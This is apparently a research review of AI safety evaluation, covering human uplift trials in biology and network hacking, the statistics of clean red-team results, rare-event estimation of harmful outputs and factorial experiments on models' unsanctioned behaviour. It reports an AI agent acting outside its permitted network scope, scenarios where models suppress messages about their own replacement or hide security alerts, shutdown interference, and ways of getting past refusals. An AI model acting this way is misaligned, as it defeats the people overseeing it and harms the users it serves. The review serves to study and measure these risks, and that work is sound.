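Novices gained far more from models when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Six sets were exam-style questions, and two involved longer work such as programming. With models, novices did better on seven of the eight sets. They got 28% right on a practical virology test, compared with 5% without models, and 41% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 10%.

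The exception was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think having the paper left less for a model to add.

They say that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they grow faster than accuracy does. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, which makes U about 3.4, still a large effect.

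The eight sets of tasks were tested on only 57 people. Ten of them answered the exam-style questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Each person therefore served as their own control, but ten people are a small basis for conclusions about novices in general. The other 47 worked on the longer problems, usually one each, and the researchers assigned them at random.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

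Models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. On questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test, novices using models did better, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone.

### Why the laboratory results were weaker

A novice taking a computer-based test can submit whatever the model suggests, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the suggestion. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating them. Some models could have helped with this too, since they accepted photographs, but 40% of the group with models never sent any.

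*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a new analysis of the trial, which suggests that manual skill was not the only obstacle. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a list before assembling them. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and a model should be able to help with it.

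In the group with models, 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis implied a success rate at the bench about half as high, because it counted all 56 people who had requested the right pieces. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones.

The people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, so the other participants might not have reached 41% even with good advice. But the models often gave bad advice, and it was hard for novices to notice. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise that an answer is incomplete.

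Some of the contrast also comes from how the researchers measured success. As Active Site explains, the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. If a model raises the success rate on each task from 40% to 50%, and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. But in groups of 76, that is a difference between five successes and nine or ten, which one or two lucky people could hide. Imprecision probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, though, because the interval for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62, below the 3.4 for computer-based problems.

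### Breaking into a network

Researchers have also run uplift trials in computer security. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people spend eight hours looking for weaknesses in a test network. They paired people with similar experience, then chose at random which member of each pair would have an AI agent. Pairing is useful in a small trial because chance alone could easily put most of the skilled people in one group.

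Participants scored points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones. The average score was 66 with the agent and 27 without it, so U was about 2.5. The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once with no human help. It scored 76, more than the average person who used it, but it never got past the outer part of the network. Of the 20 people with the agent, 13 did, compared with only 3 of the 20 people without it. By this measure, people and the agent did better together than either did alone, though the agent had only one run alone.

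### How quickly a trial goes out of date

One of the researchers on Hong and colleagues' trial wrote in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

By late 2026, the models tested in the trial were more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. After learning the trial's results, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low if bad advice was a major obstacle, because developers can correct a model's bad advice more easily than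 a novice's clumsiness.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot comparing two models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

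Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift from a new model instead of running a full trial each time. They would fit an equation to the results of past trials:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is how much uplift has tended to change with that score. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a danger level. The idea is sensible, but fitting such an equation requires many comparable trials. Benchmarks can badly mislead without such trials. In the laboratory trial, models that beat experts on written tests barely helped novices do the lab work.

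The post for METR proposes a trial about every six months, to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. This schedule would be acceptable only when a release is largely reversible. If a trial reveals a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The baseline that red teaming lacks

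Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety because it accounts for what people could do without AI. If a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas, and a school textbook contains the same explanation, the attack counts as a success even though the uplift is close to zero.

Someone could also learn to grow cells and assemble DNA by asking hundreds of ordinary questions, none of which a red team would count as harmful. The attack success rate would not reflect the resulting skill, which an uplift trial would detect. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a model adds little to people's ability to do harm.

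Uplift trials can't replace red teaming, since each one covers a few tasks and takes weeks or months, while an automated red team can try thousands of requests. Uplift is also only an indirect measure of harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So the forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

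The choice of baseline also affects the result. A control group with no AI is increasingly unlike the general public. A developer deciding whether to release another model might reasonably compare it with models that people already have, as METR's pilot did. But a series of such comparisons can hide a large total. If each of five new models multiplies performance by 1.3 relative to the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, yet together they multiply performance by about 3.7.

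### Whether uplift is a propensity

Voudouris and colleagues group uplift studies with red teaming as ways to provoke a system "into revealing risky tendencies". But the people who run uplift studies usually describe them as tests of capability. Vaccaro and colleagues want to measure "harmful capability uplift", and Hong and colleagues asked whether models improve what novices can do.

The classification affects how researchers should run a trial. They are right to remove anything that stops the model from helping when they are testing capability, but if they are testing whether the model would help, this removes the behaviour they want to study. Hong and colleagues switched the safety classifiers off, and Yu and colleagues chose a model partly because it could assist with authorised security testing without frequent safety interruptions, so both trials are mainly about capability. Zhang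 and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, so their results reflect both how much the models could help and how often they agreed to.

The combination is hard to interpret. For example, suppose that 30% of people can complete a task unaided, Model D refuses to help half of the people who ask, and Model E never refuses.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people refused | 50% | 0% |
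| Success rate of people refused | 30% | – |
| Success rate of people helped | 50% | 40% |
| Overall success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 10 points |

If r is the share of people refused and g is the gain for those who get help, the uplift as a difference is

(1 − r) × g

For Model D this is 0.5 × 20, and for Model E it is 1 × 10, so both equal 10. If a trial reports only the overall success rates, readers can't tell a powerful model that often refuses from a weaker one that always helps.

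The difference matters once someone finds a way past the refusals, because Model D's uplift then doubles to 20 points while Model E's stays at 10. Simply rewording refused requests would also raise Model D's uplift above Model E's. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting help, 87.5% of people will get help from Model D within three attempts, and its uplift will rise to 17.5 points without any change to the model.

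Researchers can separate r from g by counting refusals, or by adding a group that uses the same model without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues examined how participants fared with safeguards, and 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations goes too far, because participants were answering set questions, many of which resemble ordinary study. A model doesn't have the same reason to refuse a safe substitute as a dangerous task, even when both require the same skills.

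Even a trial that counted refusals properly would measure only how readily a model complies with requests, as an attack success rate does. It would not measure what the model does on its own initiative.

One result from Yu and colleagues' trial comes closer to showing what AI systems tend to do. Participants were allowed to test only certain parts of the network, and those with the agent told it about this limit at the start. Even so, 15 of the 20 people with the agent went outside the permitted area at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with the agent took 505 unauthorised actions and the other group took 8, though four people accounted for 87% of the 505.

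People may be partly to blame for the unauthorised actions, since they could direct the agent towards forbidden targets. But the agent took 73 unauthorised actions when it ran alone, so human direction evidently wasn't necessary. More than a fifth of the instructions people gave it during the trial were attempts to restrict or stop it. People with the agent probably did much more testing in total than the agent did alone, which gave them more chances to take unauthorised actions, so it would be fairer to compare the share of actions that were unauthorised than the totals. To measure the agent's own propensity, researchers would also need to run it alone many times and vary the circumstances, such as how clearly the instructions mark the limits.

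### How much depends on the participants

Voudouris and colleagues object that the outcome of an uplift study depends even more on the people than on the AI. In a hacking test, the outcome depends on the team's size and its members' skill, personalities, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks. They conclude that nobody can tell whether the result reflects the AI's propensity or the team's ability.

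This would be a decisive objection to a study with no control group. A randomised trial spreads people of every level of skill and motivation roughly equally across both groups, so the difference between the groups estimates what access to the model added for people like the participants. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the two groups were well matched at the start.

Participants' traits can still change the size of the uplift. Suppose a model adds nothing for complete beginners and 30 points for biology graduates. The average uplift will be 6 points in a trial where 80% of participants are beginners and the rest are graduates, but 24 points in one where only 20% are beginners. Each result is correct for its own mix of participants but would be a poor estimate for the other mix.

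*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this in the cell-growing task and found no clear sign that prior experience changed the effect. But they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so their trial couldn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

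An attacker's motivation is hard to reproduce in a study. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were also paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Someone planning an attack might work harder and continue for longer than eight weeks.

Participants in the laboratory trial worked independently, and the researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. A real group might include a trained member who lacks only one skill, which a model could supply. According to the post for METR, trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

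An uplift figure therefore describes a model, a group of people, a task and a baseline. A government needs such a figure to know whether beginners with a chatbot have become more dangerous. Voudouris and colleagues' objection applies when a developer presents the figure as a property of the model alone.

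## What a clean result shows, and how rare behaviour can be estimated

Many tests of AI systems find no problems. Suppose a developer sends a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public collection, and the model refuses every one. The developer can truthfully report that the test produced no harmful replies, but the result doesn't establish how often the model would give one.

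### The zero-event bound

Say the model has a probability p of giving a harmful reply to each request, and the requests are independent trials. The chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520 this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%. A quick approximation, 3/n, gives 0.58%.

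A rate below 0.57% can still be far too high. A model that gives a harmful reply to one request in a thousand has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of a clean result on 520 prompts. If it then receives a million such requests a day, it will give about 1,000 harmful replies daily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs 2,995 prompts to catch this model 95% of the time. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A test would need about 300,000 prompts to have the same chance of catching a model that fails once in 100,000 requests.

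### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur also works out how much weight a clean result deserves. The method compares two hypotheses, for example that the model is unsafe and fails 0.1% of the time, or that it is acceptable and fails 0.05% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by the chance of one from the acceptable model:

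0.999⁵²⁰ / 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

If the failure rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person should go from 50% to 7%. A clean run of 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur uses this result to argue against people who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

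One of Kaur's comparisons is arithmetically correct but misleading. Kaur finds that, at a 1% failure rate, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. But in 520 trials an unsafe model would produce about five failures and an acceptable one between two and three, so seeing only one failure, like seeing none, is evidence that the model is acceptable.

### Red teams that break everything

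The same calculation works for a red team. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur expresses the result in bits, where one bit is enough evidence to halve or double the odds. These are three invented cases, two of which Kaur also uses to make the point about a single campaign:

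| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio if the campaign fails | Evidence | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

In the top row, the failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of evidence. If unsafe models failed on a fixed set of prompts 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence. In the bottom row, the red team is just as good at breaking unsafe models, but its failure provides no evidence because it would have failed equally often against an acceptable model.

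The reasoning also applies when the red team succeeds, with a ratio of q₁/q₀, which is 9 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. A red team skilled enough to break nearly every model learns very little about any particular model by breaking it. Testers can't detect this problem from an attack success rate, because it doesn't measure how often the same attacks would succeed against a model they consider acceptable.

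### Positive controls

To find q₁, testers have to run the campaign against a model that they know has the fault. This is a positive control. A medical laboratory also tests a sample that it knows contains the virus, to check that a patient's negative result is informative. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

Running a control only a few times gives a rough estimate of q₁. If a red team breaks the control model in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 56% and q₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign against the real target provides about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

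The value of q₀ is harder to estimate because testers would need a model they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when nobody can estimate it, which risks giving a clean result too little weight rather than too much. A control can also mislead testers if it misbehaves openly while the real target recognises the test and behaves well, because the test would then be less sensitive to the target's faults than to the control's.

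### Why one campaign is one trial

Suppose an expert spends a day attacking a model with 100 prompts, each based on the model's response to the last, and none of them works. Treating them as 100 independent trials would put the attacks' success rate below 3%. Kaur argues that the expert has run one trial, because the prompts all depend on the same person's ideas and on each other. If the expert started with a bad idea, the other 99 prompts may have been variations on it.

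With n = 1, the zero-event bound is 95%, so the expert can say only that a campaign like this one succeeds less than 95% of the time. To bring the bound below 10%, 29 campaigns would all have to fail, each starting from scratch with a different person or a new random seed, and without using anything learned in earlier ones. A single campaign can still be strong evidence, as in the top row of the table, but only if a positive control has shown that such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models.

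Fixed sets of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because people often write them from templates. Suppose the prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results within a family. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

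All these bounds apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages from users and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This may not be a fault, since the test prompts may resemble the messages of real attackers, but Kaur had no way to check. Either way, a clean result on one kind of input sets no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is reason to think the two rates are connected.

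### A probability for every prompt

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so its failure rate can mean either the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response or the share of all responses that are harmful. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sent the model 328 prompts, took five responses to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced a harmful response. The share of responses is closer to what users experience, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

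Checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes produce a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

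Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make errors, so some of these failures may be false positives, which become more likely with repeated tries. Still, even a hundred refusals of a request don't show that the probability of failure is zero.

Testers can use elicitation to estimate the probability that a given prompt produces a behaviour. They search for prompts that produce it, then send each prompt many more times and count how often the behaviour recurs. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used this method on six open models and catalogued over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of the new responses and others in nearly all of them.

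Measuring the rate on new responses corrects for regression to the mean. But the rates are for prompts that a search selected, and they don't show how often users send similar prompts.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and expect users to send a hundred million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for predicting failures at the larger scale from tests in which none occurred.

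They begin by measuring the elicitation probability of every test query, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and most of the danger comes from the few largest. They then look at how the largest grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

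−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. According to the formula, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log Q by the same proportion.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour 1.7% of the time, though a tester who took one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen it.

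Jones and colleagues use the same probabilities to forecast two other quantities. One is the share of queries that produce the behaviour more often than some threshold, such as half the time. The other is the chance that at least one response in the deployment shows the behaviour, which can be high even if no single query is likely to produce it. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

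The forecasts were tested on requests, written by another model, for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

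Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, but a real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries users will send. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers change their queries in response to the model, which breaks the assumption. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a hundred million is a factor of 100,000.

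Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* presents this work as part of an effort to predict models' propensity for dangerous behaviour. If the queries represent future use, the forecasts describe how often a system will misbehave in that use. They don't show which circumstances cause the misbehaviour, so a developer would have to make new forecasts before offering the model to a different kind of customer.

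A second experiment came closer to studying how circumstances affect behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They could forecast the highest probability of a bad choice fairly well. But they treated the instructions as random draws and looked for the worst result, without estimating how any feature of a job affected the choice. Choosing an answer from a list is also weak evidence of how an agent would act.

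### Sampling from a less safe model

To measure a one in 10,000 failure by ordinary sampling, testers need tens of thousands of responses to a single prompt. Importance sampling is a shortcut. Testers take responses from a different model that fails more readily, called the proposal, and correct for the difference:

estimated rate = average of h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

Here y is a response from the proposal, and h(y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives y with probability p(y), and the proposal gives it with probability q(y).

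Suppose a model has only one harmful answer to a prompt and gives it with a probability of one in 10,000, while the proposal gives it half the time. In 500 responses from the proposal, the testers will see it about 250 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the model's true probability. With ordinary sampling, the testers would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 500 responses.

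Angell and colleagues create the proposal model by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the original model's internal activity to make it less inclined to refuse. Sometimes the steered model writes only the first few words and the original finishes the response, which keeps the two models' responses similar. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, though it was tested on only 20 leading questions for each. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

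Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the proposal distribution by changing the model's parameters, and they need no examples of the behaviour to start. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, and they measured some events as rare as one in a billion. The events were harmless and verifiable, such as particular words appearing in the text, and the larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

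Both methods estimate the failure rate for one fixed prompt, which is a single point on the response function. They estimate it far more precisely than a red team could.

### When the less safe model fails differently

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the proposal fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model gives harmful advice as a list once in 100,000 responses and as a story nine times in 100,000, for a total of one in 10,000. The proposal gives the list in half of its responses but the story in only one in 100,000. In 500 responses, the testers will almost certainly see lists and no stories, so their estimate will be about one in 100,000, ten times too low.

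A story will turn up about once in 200 attempts. Its weight is 9, so it adds 9/500 to the estimate, bringing it to about 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. The method is right on average, but hardly any individual estimate is close.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into the first kind of error when it used importance sampling to look for early signs that a model was learning to cheat in training. Its early estimates were orders of magnitude too low. The trend in those estimates still predicted perfectly which kinds of cheating would emerge, though EleutherAI warns that its setup may not reflect real training.

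In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely various methods reproduce a model's genuine failures. They collected a billion responses from a very small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, picked out those with features such as swearing or Chinese characters, and compared them with the samples each method produced. Methods that need little compute, including special instructions and steering, gave samples that differed greatly from the genuine ones, and adding compute hardly helped. Training a model on genuine examples eventually worked better, but it required first finding those examples by ordinary sampling.

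Xun and colleagues measured the samples rather than the errors in estimated rates, so their results don't contradict the accuracy that Angell and colleagues report. But the results are a reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion if nobody has checked the method on events with a known probability.

### The propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, devised the propensity bound in 2025 to help train models that search for prompts. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that when a well-trained target refuses nearly everything, the searching model scores zero on almost every prompt, so the scores don't show which prompts came closest to working. The bound addresses this by giving partial credit. It uses responses from a version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts for how likely the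 original target would have been to give them.

Such a bound follows from importance sampling. Let s(y) be a judge's score for response y, from 0 to 1, and let P be the average score that the original model would get. Then P is the average of s(y) × p(y) / q(y) over the proposal's responses. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log P ≥ average of log[s(y) × p(y) / q(y)]

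The right-hand side is the bound. Suppose the original model has two fully harmful answers, with probabilities of 0.009% and 0.001%, and the proposal gives each of them half the time. The true rate is 0.01%. Dividing each answer's original probability by its probability under the proposal gives 0.018% and 0.002%. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios and exponentiating the result gives a bound of 0.006%. If the proposal gave the two answers in the original model's nine-to-one ratio, the bound would equal the true rate.

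A high bound is therefore evidence that a model fails at least that often, but a low bound doesn't show that failures are rare, because the proposal may be a poor match.

Searchers trained with the propensity bound found several open models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says that such techniques find situations where a behaviour might occur but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. Despite its name, the propensity bound is a lower limit on how often a behaviour occurs in response to prompts that a searcher wrote, so developers can't use it to measure a tendency across circumstances.

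### Reaching a rare event in stages

Some methods estimate rare behaviour without using a less safe model. If one response in 100 starts to go wrong, and one in 100 of those becomes harmful, the overall rate is one in 10,000. Testers can estimate each step from a few hundred samples by copying the partial responses that have started to go wrong and having the model continue each copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a technique of this kind from physics without changing how the model generates text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique to the model's internal activity, because text is hard to change by small amounts.

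These methods work best when testers can tell how close a response is to the behaviour they are looking for. This is easy to judge when a story gradually becomes more toxic, but hard when an agent either deletes a database or doesn't.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, 2026) reports a hundred-million-fold improvement over ordinary sampling. It uses another technique from physics, which repeatedly alters a response and keeps the changes that bring it closer to the rare event. Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tried Dorman's approach on events with known probabilities and found none rarer than about one in 100,000. All three approaches estimate how often a model's own randomness leads to an event from a given starting point, and a different starting point can give a completely different estimate.

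### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the refusals. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

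That was the worst of the 25 versions, and the lower figure is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. But Angell and colleagues confirmed that the versions with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer tries. They conclude that the rate for a single prompt is a poor guide to how a model will behave once released.

In a test covering more than one prompt, estimates from 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was an easy test because the rewordings seem to have been divided at random, so both groups would have included versions of nearly every request, and because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

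They suggest that future work should simulate ordinary users and estimate the failure rate on each of their prompts. Averaging these rates over a representative sample of prompts would give the rate in expected use. The sample must still be large, even if the estimate for each prompt is precise. If nearly all the harm comes from one prompt in a million, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

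## Experiments that vary the circumstances

If rewording a request can change a model's failure rate more than a million-fold, researchers can infer little from the rate for one prompt about how the model will behave elsewhere. They can average over many prompts, or they can deliberately change the circumstances and estimate how much each change affects the behaviour. Experiments that change the circumstances come closer than any search for failures to estimating the response function that Voudouris and colleagues want.

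### Twelve factors in random combinations

Suppose researchers suspect that a threat of replacement makes an AI office assistant more likely to hide messages. They can list all the features they think might matter, such as the threat, human monitoring and the wording of the instructions, and randomly choose which ones appear in each run. If they only compared one scenario with and without the threat, the result might hold only for that scenario. Randomizing also makes monitoring about equally common in runs with and without the threat, so it can't explain a difference between them. Every run provides evidence about every feature, so the researchers need fewer runs than if they tested each feature separately.

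Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of the circumstances, which they call factors, across 628,653 runs of 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The newest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now about a year old. The researchers registered their questions and methods in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

The runs took place in 11 simulated environments based on six scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In others, a spam filter could bury a security alert about an AI system, and an AI security analyst could fail to report that a model had tried to copy itself elsewhere.

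Järviniemi and colleagues call all of this unsanctioned behaviour, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or people's intentions. They avoid the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values differ from people's, and much of what they saw has other plausible explanations.

They call six of the factors strategic because the theory of instrumental convergence suggests these would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. For example, such a system would have more reason to misbehave if people planned to replace it, and less if someone was going to check its work. The other six, such as the date in the scenario, don't change what the system stands to gain.

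### The logistic model

The factors have between two and eight possible values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues had an average of about 2,500 runs for each model in each environment, so they couldn't measure every combination. They assumed instead that each factor has its own separate effect, and fitted this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

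P is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour. The baseline, b, accounts for differences in how much models misbehave and how tempting environments are. Each c is the contribution of one factor and depends on that factor's value in the run. The formula needs only 53 such contributions to cover all 7.4 million combinations.

In this statistical model, each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed amount. Suppose an AI system misbehaves 5% of the time, and two factors each multiply the odds by 1.5. One factor alone raises the rate to 7.3%, and both together raise it to 10.6%.

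Järviniemi and colleagues report these multipliers, called odds ratios, because percentage points can be misleading. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first makes misbehavior five times as common and the second barely changes it. Their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. Rises from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. Researchers can therefore compare a factor's effect on a model that rarely misbehaves with its effect on one that often does.

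They also argue that changes in a rate are more informative than the rate itself. Suppose a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than its predecessor did. Its training may have weakened a tendency towards self-preservation, or made the model less likely to interfere with any process people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a threat doesn't look like a shutdown. Researchers can get evidence about self-preservation by varying whether interference would save the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

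### What changed the models' behaviour

| Type | Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the model had a stated goal | Among the largest increases |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario had different aims | Among the largest increases |
| Strategic | Threat | Replacement, a milder threat or none | Less consistent |
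| Strategic | Privacy of reasoning | Whether people could supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether someone would review the model's actions | Weak and inconsistent |
| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Weak and inconsistent |
| Non-strategic | Instruction against misalignment | Whether the instructions discouraged unwanted actions | Among the largest decreases |
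| Non-strategic | Independence | Instructions to act alone or to consult people | Large, in the expected direction |
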